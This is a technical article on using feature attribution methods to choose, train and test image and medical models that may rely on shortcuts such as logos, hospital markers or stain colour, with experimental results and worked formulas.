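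To measure the consequences, the researchers trained two simple classifiers on each representation, one to distinguish eight kinds of truck and one to distinguish 16 kinds of fish. The table gives their accuracy in per cent.

| Representation | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every image | Fish, original | Fish, a person in every image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
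| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

CLIP was the best choice for the original truck images. When every image had a logo added, CLIP fell behind the network trained with labels, and its lead over Barlow Twins shrank from 4.8 points to 0.3. In more than half of its errors, it now labelled another vehicle as a garbage truck.

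The truck experiment is convincing because the researchers changed only the logo. In the fish experiment, they kept only the images in which a detector found a person, then reweighted the classes so that a person's presence was less predictive of the species. Those images may simply be harder to classify, since even the network trained with labels lost 2 points on them. CLIP's attributions centred on faces, yet it lost only 2.7 points, while Barlow Twins lost 7.5. The attributions gave good reason to suspect both models, but a buyer couldn't have used them to estimate how much accuracy was at stake.

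### How the error reaches a diagnosis

The COVID-19 experiment traced how a shortcut passed from a foundation model to a medical classifier. Kauffmann and colleagues simulated the early pandemic, when positive scans were scarce, by merging X-rays from two collections. They used 2,597 X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and 342 with COVID-19 and 193 without from a collection on GitHub.

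A classifier built on PubMedCLIP reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6% on 70 positive and 70 negative test images. Its false positive rate was 14% overall, but 0% on the 45 negatives from NIH and 40% on the 25 from GitHub. The GitHub negatives were more varied and closer to what a hospital would see.

The classifier was a linear support vector machine, whose score can be written in terms of the similarities that BiLRP explains:

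score(x) = θ + Σᵢ αᵢ × similarity(x, xᵢ)

where xᵢ are training images, and the αᵢ and θ are numbers set in training. A new X-ray thus moves towards the class of the training images it resembles. Most negative training images came from the NIH and had their annotations in the upper right corner. GitHub's negatives had different annotations, so they resembled the NIH negatives less and often ended up among the positives.

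Comparing accuracy by source would have revealed the same gap, but only to someone who knew where each scan came from. BiLRP needed neither the source nor the diagnostic task. The training data also contributed to the error. Every positive image came from GitHub and about 94% of the negative training images came from the NIH, so any representation that revealed the source would have made a similar error likely. The researchers report no results for a second foundation model on this task, so it is unclear how much a better choice would have helped.

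PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an account by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work. The shortcut had therefore passed through two rounds of adaptation before it reached the diagnosis. BIFOLD calls widely used models such as CLIP a single point of failure.

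### Repairing a candidate

A buyer who has the model's weights may be able to repair a shortcut instead of rejecting the model. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the activation maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most strongly to text. Removing five maps almost eliminated the 4.5-point loss in accuracy that the logo caused on trucks, leaving accuracy at 85.2% for the original images and 85.0% with the logo. Removing 20 maps reduced both figures to 81.2%. They report no such repair for the fish or the X-rays, where separating the shortcut from useful information may be harder.

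The researchers also repaired a shortcut that was only partly visible in ordinary heat maps. In factory inspection, a model learns what good products look like and gives a high score to anything unusual. One simple model, D2Neighbors, compares each photograph pixel by pixel with photographs of good products. Its heat maps mostly marked the real defects, plus some irrelevant background. The researchers then attributed the score to coarse and fine patterns as well as to pixels, and found that the background contribution came mostly from very fine detail.

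They then shrank the photographs with different software, which smooths the edges. The images were arguably better, but the share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector built on a pre-trained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. With the new software still in use, blurring the input before it reached the model raised D2Neighbors' score to 0.93 and PatchCore's to 0.96. These averages cover five of the benchmark's 15 product categories, which the researchers chose because D2Neighbors originally did well on them.

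Repairing the foundation model benefits every application built on it, so developers don't have to repeat the repair for each classifier. Developers can also penalise a known shortcut during training.

### Medical models that recognise the hospital

Pathology is the field where researchers have tested foundation models most thoroughly for shortcuts of this kind. Laboratories stain tissue differently and use different scanners, so a microscope image carries traces of the hospital it came from. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 image patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar representations and calculated a robustness index:

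R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

with both counts summed over all patches. If an average patch has 30 neighbours with its own cancer type and 40 from its own centre, the index is 0.75. A value below 1 means that the centre shapes the representation more than the disease does.

Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h had 0.93 and Phikon-v2 had 0.74. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would have ranked Phikon-v2 above UNI2-h, because a simple classifier identified the cancer type correctly in 83.0% of cases with Phikon-v2 and 75.4% with UNI2-h. With Phikon-v2, a classifier could also identify the medical centre 99.3% of the time. When it got a patch's cancer type wrong, more than 95% of the closest neighbours that caused the error came from the patch's own centre, compared with 20% by chance. De Jong and colleagues doubt that such accuracy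 would carry over to new hospitals.

Larger studies have found the same weakness. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues scored 20 pathology models between 0.463 and 0.877 on a later index, and that none was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to do better (correlation 0.692). *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the benchmark behind this index, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. The index uses a different scale from de Jong and colleagues' ratio, so the two scores aren't comparable.

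A buyer needs to know whether a ranking of models on public data will hold for their own data. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) gives some reason to expect that it will. Its measure ranked 20 models similarly on three benchmarks (a correlation of about 0.90) and closely tracked how far classifiers built on those models learned shortcuts. Further training can also change the ranking. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that such training raised the PathoROB index of every model tested, by between 0.048 and 0.366, and brought the models towards about 0.9. Before rejecting a model with a poor score, a buyer may therefore want to look for a version that has been fine-tuned in this way.

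None of these pathology measures is a feature attribution. A stain colours the whole image, so a heat map has no specific area to mark, just as LIME couldn't show that a sepia tone caused the label "retro". Heat maps work better on chest X-rays because the shortcuts there often have a location. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the risk that a model trained at a large hospital relies on the facility code stamped in the corner of each image, then fails at a clinic whose scanner stamps a different code or none. A heat map can show that the model relies on that corner of the image.

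### A procedure for comparing candidates

These studies suggest a procedure in five steps:

1. **Define the task and narrow the field.** Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*, argue that nobody can establish the trustworthiness of a foundation model in general, only that of a particular application. They recommend setting measurable targets for the application first and then using public benchmarks to find suitable candidates.
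2. **Give every candidate the same inputs.** These should come from the intended use and include the variation expected there, such as several hospitals and scanners. Each model may need its own resizing or padding, but the original images should be identical.
3. **Compute the attributions alike.** The method, the baseline, the settings and the output to be explained should all match. If the candidates return only representations, the buyer can train the same kind of small classifier on each and explain its score, or explain similarities as BiLRP does.
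4. **Have an expert in the subject review them.** Clustering can reduce thousands of heat maps to a few groups, but someone must judge whether each pattern is legitimate.
5. **Remove the suspected shortcut and measure the loss.** The edit should leave everything else unchanged, and every candidate should face the same edit.

Lapuschkin and colleagues followed the second step when they compared versions of a network at 200 stages of learning the video game Breakout. They recorded one game by the fully trained network, took 1,000 frames from it and gave the same frames to every version. If each version had played its own games, the weaker ones would never have reached the situations that called for advanced play.

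They also had to put the attributions on a common scale, since better-trained versions predicted higher scores and so had more relevance to distribute. For each object, such as the ball, they calculated

r = (relevance on the object / total relevance) × (area of the frame / area of the object)

An object that fills 2% of the frame and receives 10% of the relevance has r = 5, whatever the size of the model's output. A buyer could use the same calculation to compare how strongly two X-ray models respond to a stamped code. It works best when the contributions are mostly positive, because a total close to zero would inflate the ratio.

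The expert's knowledge matters most when the pattern is part of the medical setting. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model that classified chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. One of the concepts it used most was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. An engineer might accept this as a sign of illness, but a doctor would recognise that the wires show only that someone already suspected the patient was ill, so they are useless for finding new cases.

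For the fifth step, the ideal test data show the same object with and without the shortcut. *SCORPION* (2025) provides such data for scanners, with 480 tissue samples each scanned on five machines. If a model's answer for one sample changes between scanners, the tissue can't be the reason. Without such pairs, the buyer can erase a tag or paste one in, as in the horse and truck experiments. Erasing a patch of the same size elsewhere in the image is a useful control, because the edit itself may change the model's answer.

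The choice then depends on both the measured loss and how often the shortcut will mislead the model in use. In the truck experiment, let p be the share of all vehicles in use, of any type, that carry the logo. If accuracy changes in proportion to p, CLIP's accuracy is 85.0 − 4.5p percent and that of the network trained with labels is 83.8 − 0.6p percent. CLIP is therefore the better choice only if fewer than about 31% of vehicles carry the logo. This calculation shows how to make the decision, but the 31% threshold is fragile because the test set had only 400 images, so CLIP's initial lead of 1.2 points amounts to about five trucks.

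### When the vendor returns only outputs

A buyer who can use a model only through an online interface is limited to attribution methods that need only the model's outputs, such as occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP, and can't remove the activation maps behind a shortcut. The buyer can still carry out the fifth step of the procedure, because pasting a logo onto a photograph doesn't require access to the model's weights.

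How much these methods show depends on what the vendor returns:

- **A representation** is the most useful output. A buyer who knows which hospital each image came from can calculate de Jong and colleagues' robustness index from representations alone. It's also possible to cover one part of an image and see how far its similarity to another image falls, which gives a rough substitute for BiLRP.
- **A score or probability** is enough for the usual output-only attributions.
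- **A bare label** shows only changes large enough to alter the decision. If covering a stamped code lowers a probability from 0.95 to 0.60, the label stays the same and occlusion finds no effect.

The number of queries can be a practical obstacle. Dividing an image into a 7 by 7 grid and covering each cell in turn takes 50 queries, including one for the original, so 200 test images require 10,000 queries per candidate. Kernel SHAP with 2,000 altered copies per image would require 400,000. It may be more efficient to compute attributions for a few dozen images, form a suspicion and use the remaining queries to test it.

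An attribution made this way also reflects the whole service, including any processing the vendor adds around the model. Mock and colleagues mention that providers filter inputs and outputs and may add text to a user's request before passing it on. If a filter blocks some of the altered copies, its effect could be mistaken for that of the missing feature. The vendor may also replace the model later, and attributions for the old version are little evidence of how the new one behaves. A buyer can ask for a fixed version and repeat the tests when it changes.

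### Different inputs and tokenisers

Even with full access, the attribution scores from two models may not be comparable. Lapuschkin and colleagues had this problem with their horse classifiers. The Fisher vector classifier works with statistics of image regions, so LRP had to spread each contribution evenly over a region, and the classifier's heat maps were coarser than the network's. A coarser map here doesn't mean that the model relies less on detail.

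Models for tabular data may use different columns. If one lender's model uses income and another uses both income and occupation, income may have a larger contribution in the first model because it also carries information about occupation. This can happen even if both models make nearly the same decisions.

The problem is less obvious in language models. A tokeniser splits text into the pieces a model receives, and different models' tokenisers can split the same word differently. Suppose two models add 6 points to a score when a text contains both "not" and "employed", and nothing when either is missing. The first model receives "employed" as one piece, so the Shapley value gives 3 points to each word. The second receives it as "employ" and "ed", and adds the 6 points only when both pieces and "not" are present. The Shapley value then divides the points equally among the three pieces, so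 "not" gets 2 and "employed" gets 4 in total. Removing whole words affects both models identically, but their attributions differ even after adding up the pieces of "employed".

The buyer can solve this by choosing units that both models share, such as whole words or marked regions of the original image, and removing each unit completely before the tokeniser or resizing software runs. Both models in the example then give 3 and 3. The outputs must also be on the same scale, because a contribution of 0.2 to a probability isn't the same as 0.2 to a raw score. If the models have no common units or scale, the buyer can still compare how much accuracy each one loses after the same edit to the same inputs.

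## What can attribution contribute during training?

Developers usually train a model many times and adjust the data and settings between runs. Attributions can show them what to fix in the data. Developers can also build attribution into training by penalising the model when it responds to features that a person has marked as irrelevant.

### Finding faults in the data

A leak is information in the training data that gives away the label but will be missing or meaningless in real use. It usually shows up as a score that looks too good. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes a study in which a classifier identified Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from only the silent parts of voice recordings. With no speech to analyse, the classifier was probably responding to differences in recording conditions. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025)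 describes a deliberate leak, with a cough added to every recording of happy speech. The model's AUC for "happy" (the chance that it ranks a random happy recording above a random other one) rose from 0.761 to 0.943. Such a jump shows that something is wrong, and attribution over time can help locate the cause by showing which part of the recording to listen to.

Irrelevant columns in a table can do the same damage. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, joined four measurements of iris flowers to 30 measurements of tumours, so that the flower's species always matched the tumour's class. Their network classified 92% of test cases correctly, but only 81% once they removed the flower columns from the test data. The network's gradients showed that it relied on the flower columns. LIME didn't, because the only feature it identified as important came from the tumour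 data. If a single attribution method doesn't flag a column, that is therefore only weak evidence that the column is harmless.

Attributions can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) used SpRAy, the heat map clustering described earlier, to find a colour difference between two hospitals' tissue images. In one dataset, SpRAy instead grouped images by a black bar that appeared only in pictures of healthy tissue. In a set of celebrity photographs, it grouped faces by background colour, which suggests that the background was correlated with hair colour.

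Mislabelled records are harder to find, since a feature attribution doesn't trace a prediction back to training examples. But if the model disagrees with a record's label and the attribution shows sensible evidence against that label, a person should check it. This works best on records held out of training, because a large network can memorise wrong labels. Delzer and Bender's networks reached 100% training accuracy on three of four versions of the celebrity data, whose labels are known to contain errors. Ross and colleagues suggest another way to choose records for review, which is to train several models that rely on different features and look at the cases where they disagree.

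Labels can be accurate but measure the wrong thing. Ross and colleagues describe a hospital model that treated asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients. Patients with asthma had better outcomes because they had received better care. Every label was correct, but a doctor who saw that asthma made a negative contribution to the predicted risk could spot the problem.

### Dropping features by their SHAP rank

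Developers commonly reduce the number of features by ranking them by average absolute SHAP value and dropping those at the bottom. But the ranking measures how far each feature moves the current model's output, not whether the next model would perform worse without it. A feature that leaks the label would probably rank near the top, so this procedure would keep it.

Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, tested when feature rankings place the relevant features at the top. They used synthetic data in which they knew the relevant features, and drew 100 random resamples of each dataset. Six features were relevant in the test with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. They compared SHAP with SAGE, which divides the model's predictive performance among the features, and with Shapley effects, which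 divide among them the variation in the model's output across the dataset.

With 100 examples of the rarer class per feature, all three methods almost never found the full set. With 200, SAGE and Shapley effects found it most of the time, but SHAP still rarely did. Like SHAP, Shapley effects describe the model's output rather than its accuracy, so that distinction can't fully explain SHAP's failure. Averaging local values may be part of the problem. The models' test AUC averaged 1.0 with every method, so it wouldn't have revealed a wrong selection. With logistic regression, a simpler model, SAGE and Shapley effects did fairly well with only 18 examples per feature. The study covers only four synthetic datasets, so these numbers are not general thresholds.

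Even a SHAP value of exactly zero doesn't make a feature safe to drop. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, construct a model that depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero for every record in the data. A smaller example works the same way. Suppose a model computes

f = x₁ × (1 − 4x₂²)

and the data contain four equally common records: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). For all four, the output equals x₁. Now take the record (1, 0), with missing features filled in from the data independently of the others. If x₁ comes first, x₂ is 0 half the time, which gives an output of 1, and 1 or −1 the other half, which gives −3. The average is −1, compared with a starting value of 0, so x₁ contributes −1. If x₁ comes second, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and contributes +1. Its SHAP value is therefore 0, and x₂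 gets all the credit. Without x₁, however, nobody could tell (1, 0) from (−1, 0).

The −3 comes from combinations such as (1, 1), which never occur in the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column separately before computing the SHAP values, so that the average also covers such combinations. In the example, this raises the average absolute value for x₁ from 0 to 0.5. They prove that a feature with a small average on the shuffled data has little effect on the model's output and can safely be removed. But a feature with a large average may still be unnecessary. To find out, the developer has to retrain without it and compare the two models on held-out data.

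### Penalising the attribution

Deleting a column is simple, but an irrelevant patch may appear in a different part of each image. Ross and colleagues instead penalise the model for responding to it. Their training loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible, is

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ ( Aₙᵢ × ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

- The first term is the ordinary prediction error. For example n, yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. The term grows as the correct class gets a lower probability.
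- The second term is the attribution penalty. Aₙᵢ is 1 if a person has marked feature i as irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how strongly a small change in that feature would change the log probabilities, summed over the classes. Squaring it penalises positive and negative effects alike.
- The third term keeps the model's weights θⱼ small, which is a standard way to limit overfitting.

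The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. Ross and colleagues mostly used λ₁ = 1,000. At that setting, a marked pixel with a derivative of 0.02 adds 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.4 to the loss, about as much as giving the correct class a probability of 67% does.

Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients in irrelevant places rather than enlarge them in relevant ones, because even a relevant feature can have a small gradient when the model is confident. Developers normally choose a constant such as λ₁ by accuracy on validation data, but those data often contain the same shortcut as the training data, so a model that uses it scores well. They recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are of similar size. If λ₁ is much higher, the model doesn't learn from the labels and does no better than guessing.

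Their main test used handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training data but was random in the test data. Without the penalty, the network was right on 99.6% of training images and 55% of test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reached on ordinary digits. On the flower and tumour data, the penalty made accuracy almost the same with and without the flower columns.

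### Letting a person correct the model

Someone has to supply the marks. This takes little work for a table, where one list of irrelevant columns can cover every row, but much more for images that each need their own mask. In a simple experiment with coloured pixels, Ross and colleagues needed marks on about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the data, to make a network switch from one rule to another. Fifty were enough when every training batch included some marked examples. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) reported success with marks on 20% of the training examples and found that the quality of the marks mattered more than their number.

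An interactive approach reduces the need to foresee every shortcut. In each round, a person reviews the model's predictions and attributions and marks what the model should have ignored, and training continues with those corrections. Ghitu and colleagues cite 2020 work by Schramowski and others as an example.

Ross and colleagues also propose a version in which the expert only chooses between finished models. After training one model, the software marks the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant and trains another, which has to find a different rule. On the digits with grey squares, a single repetition restored normal accuracy. Later models partly relied on the squares again, so the expert can't assume the last model is the best.

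Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) asks the person to judge altered images instead of attributions:

1. Software changes each image slightly until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A person decides whether the altered image really belongs to the new class.
3. If it doesn't, the image joins the training data with its original label.
4. The classifier trains further on the enlarged dataset.

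Suppose a classifier changes its answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" after software alters only a watermark. A person reviewing the change rejects it, and training on the new image teaches the classifier that the watermark doesn't indicate a smile. Delzer and Bender generated four altered images for each original, so a person would have to judge 4,000 images for a dataset of 1,000 photographs. They used a second model instead of a person.

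### Removing a shortcut after training

Some methods repair a finished model once someone has labelled which images contain the shortcut. P-ClArC compares the network's internal activations for images with and without it, and finds the direction v in which they differ. It then adds a step that replaces each activation a with

a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

where v has length 1 and z is the average activation of images without the shortcut. If v is (0, 1), a is (3, 5) and z is (2, 1), the result is (3, 1). The part along v now matches the average clean image, and the rest is unchanged. RR-ClArC leaves the activations alone and trains the model further with a penalty on its sensitivity to v. This is Ross and colleagues' idea applied to an internal direction instead of marked pixels, so it can also deal with a colour cast that covers the whole image.

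Delzer and Bender compared these methods under difficult conditions. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation. In the "symmetric" versions, the shortcut matched the label 98% of the time, and only eight training images in each class went against the pattern. In the "asymmetric" versions, the shortcut was common in only one of the two classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent. All columns after the first show the average over four groups (each class with and without the shortcut), so relying on the shortcut no longer raises the score.

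| Data (shortcut) | Uncorrected, shortcut intact | Uncorrected, group average | Better of two methods without explanations | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 97.5 | 51.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric (watermark) | 94.0 | 51.3 | 57.5 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, asymmetric (gender) | 89.0 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
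| Cancer tissue, symmetric (hospital colour) | 99.0 | 55.3 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Cancer tissue, asymmetric (hospital colour) | 88.5 | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Ovarian follicles (size) | 89.3 | 72.5 | 82.7 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD performed best most often, but it had advantages that a developer might lack. The model that stood in for the expert had learned from balanced data, and a developer who had such data wouldn't need the repair. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. On the asymmetric tissue data, CFKD made no difference to average accuracy, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

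The other methods in the table used true labels for the shortcut, which developers rarely have. Delzer and Bender tried to get these labels by clustering heat maps, but the results were usable for only five of nine dataset versions. Repairing a model with poor labels can also make it worse. With the labels from clustering, RR-ClArC's accuracy on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected model.

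Developers can also clean the training data and retrain the model. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) proposes using attributions to decide which components to remove from the data.

### When only the heat map improves

The attribution penalty constrains the gradient only at the training examples, so a model can still use a feature whose gradient is zero there. In the digit experiment, the grey squares had only ten shades in training, one for each digit. A network could learn a step function that is flat at each of those shades and jumps between them. The shade would then determine the answer even though the penalty was zero. Ross and colleagues' network evidently didn't do this, but a more flexible one might.

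Ghitu and colleagues therefore penalise the largest gradient within a set distance of each example:

λ × max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖ m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ) ‖

Here m marks the irrelevant features, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and ξ is a change smaller than ε to the marked features. The staircase now incurs a penalty if ε is large enough to reach a jump. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, so they approximate it, for instance by trying random changes. They report 20% fewer errors than earlier methods, for example 8 errors instead of 10 in every 100 cases.

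A direct test of the approach gives less encouraging results. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. They compared attribution penalties with a simpler use of the same masks, training the model on extra copies that showed only the garment. They measured accuracy on images where the shortcut was random.

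On average, attribution penalties raised the garment's share of the attribution by up to 14 percentage points, but accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on the garment alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the heat maps less. These averages include cases where the shortcut was weak and there was little to correct. However, Dembinsky and colleagues chose the penalty strength that scored best on the randomised test images, so the gains are probably overstated.

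The heat maps also improved most under gradient-based methods, the kind the penalty used in training. Changes were weaker and less consistent under occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which suggests that some of the improvement was specific to the measure being optimised. Garment-only copies worked best against corner squares and strongly matched backgrounds, but less well against the colour cast, which also covers the garment.

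Such results don't rule out attribution penalties, but developers need to judge the penalties by how the model performs when the shortcut stops working. If a model relies entirely on a shortcut that matches the label 98% of the time in two equally common classes, its accuracy will be 98% on similar data, 50% if the shortcut is random and 0% if the shortcut always points to the wrong class. Delzer and Bender's uncorrected model for the symmetric squares came close to this pattern, with accuracy of 97.5% on validation data, 51.1% on balanced data and 1.8% in the worst group, where the shortcut pointed to the wrong class.

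As a further check, Dembinsky and colleagues test the model on images that contain only the garment and on images that contain only the shortcut. If it scores 60% on the first and 80% on the second, it still depends more on the shortcut, however good its heat maps look. A successful repair may lower accuracy on the original test data, because using the shortcut raises accuracy there.

These tests require someone to know what the shortcut is and to have enough examples without it. Delzer and Bender had only two validation images in each of the smallest groups, which made their choice of settings unreliable. If nobody has identified the shortcut, the closest substitute is testing on data from a source not used in training, such as another hospital.

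## Does attribution find faults in validation and testing?

Testing accuracy on held-out data can miss a shortcut, and a test on data from another hospital can show that a model fails but not why. A subgroup test compares accuracy between recorded groups, such as men and women, so it can't be run for a shortcut that nobody has noticed and recorded. Attribution needs neither data from a second source nor a list of groups. In experiments, it has helped investigators explain known failures and confirm suspected shortcuts, but it has been much less reliable at alerting them to faults they weren't looking for.

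### Explaining a failure at another hospital

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to test whether the results would hold on X-rays from other sources. Their first dataset combined positive X-rays from GitHub with negative ones from the NIH, the same sources that Kauffmann and colleagues later used, and their second came from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the first dataset did well on held-out images from it but lost half their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the second dataset also did poorly on the first.

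Such a drop can have causes other than shortcuts. Complex networks may be more prone to learn irrelevant patterns, so the researchers tried two simpler models. The labels may also have meant different things, because most of the GitHub images came from scientific publications and probably showed clear signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The researchers relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The drop remained with the simpler models and with the new labels. Shortcuts were now the best explanation, but the researchers couldn't identify them from the accuracy figures.

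The researchers then computed heat maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines (here, the COVID-negative training images). The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows and other annotations, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely look for COVID-19 in any of these places, and the side markers differed in style between the positive and negative collections.

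To test whether the markers mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one, dividing them by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's log odds as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's log odds more. They also moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where positive X-rays usually showed them, and the log odds rose by 6.57. These results show that the network responds to markers and positioning, but they come from individual images and don't measure how often either one decides a diagnosis.

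The investigation also showed why a good result at an outside hospital doesn't rule out shortcuts. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images similarly in both datasets, so a network could use it as a shortcut in Spain as well. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in images from new hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 status in both places, it raises the outside score too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of disease. They inferred this from the half that was lost and from evidence that shortcuts could also explain some of the remainder, but didn't measure the share directly.

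Some developers still rely on external testing alone. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* describes a 2026 model that distinguishes COVID-19 from viral pneumonia and was tested on images from a separate institution. The developers acknowledge that they didn't compute attributions or run targeted tests for shortcuts, such as masking the markers or everything outside the lungs, and that they can't fully rule out shortcut effects.

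### Asking people to judge a faulty model

DeGrave and colleagues were experts who already suspected a shortcut. When Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016, they gave early evidence that other people can also find shortcuts from attributions. They deliberately trained a poor classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight of the predictions were correct, but the classifier had labelled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky.

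At first, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the background.

The change is large, but the experiment made the fault easy to find. Snow is easy to notice, and the two errors were strong clues even without LIME. The students also answered the same questions twice about the same pictures, which may have prompted some to reconsider, and no group repeated the questions without explanations. Nobody judged a sound classifier, so the experiment can't show whether LIME would also have reduced trust in a good model.

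In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested attribution methods on a sound model and on several kinds of planted fault. To create one fault, they trained a network on birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto bamboo forests. When shown backgrounds with no animal, the network still predicted the animal paired with that background 97% of the time, so it had clearly learned to use the background. Heat maps from most of the 15 attribution methods marked the background.

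In another test, they gave 10% of the training images the wrong label. They compared each mislabelled image's heat map with the one from a network that had learned the correct label, using SSIM, a visual similarity score that is 1 for identical images. The scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so a person looking at the heat map would have had little chance of spotting the wrong label.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heat maps, and said, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether they would recommend the model for sale. The table gives the median ratings.

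| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many noisy copies of the image.) Testers mostly gave the model's visibly wrong predictions as their reason for the low ratings in the last row, so those ratings are not clear evidence that attribution helped. For the model that relied on the background, most testers noticed that the heat map highlighted an unexpected part of the image. Some recommended the model anyway, and with Integrated Gradients its median rating was no lower than the sound model's.

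### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

The testers in the 2020 study saw images that contained the shortcut. In practice, a tester may not know which images to look at. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) therefore separated shortcuts the tester suspects from those the tester doesn't know about. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and made one class recognisable by a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

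The researchers first tested which networks used the shortcut. They took images that lacked the shortcut and that the network had assigned to other classes, added the shortcut, and measured the share that the network then assigned to the class associated with it. If the share was above 85%, they treated the network as relying on the shortcut. They counted a network as sound only if the share was below 10% for every class and all three shortcuts.

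For images that contained the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared each heat map with an ideal one that marked only the tag. The table shows the average SSIM. They regard scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and scores above 0.75 as high.

| Method | Hands, network uses the tag | Hands, network ignores it | Dogs, network uses the tag | Dogs, network ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
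| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

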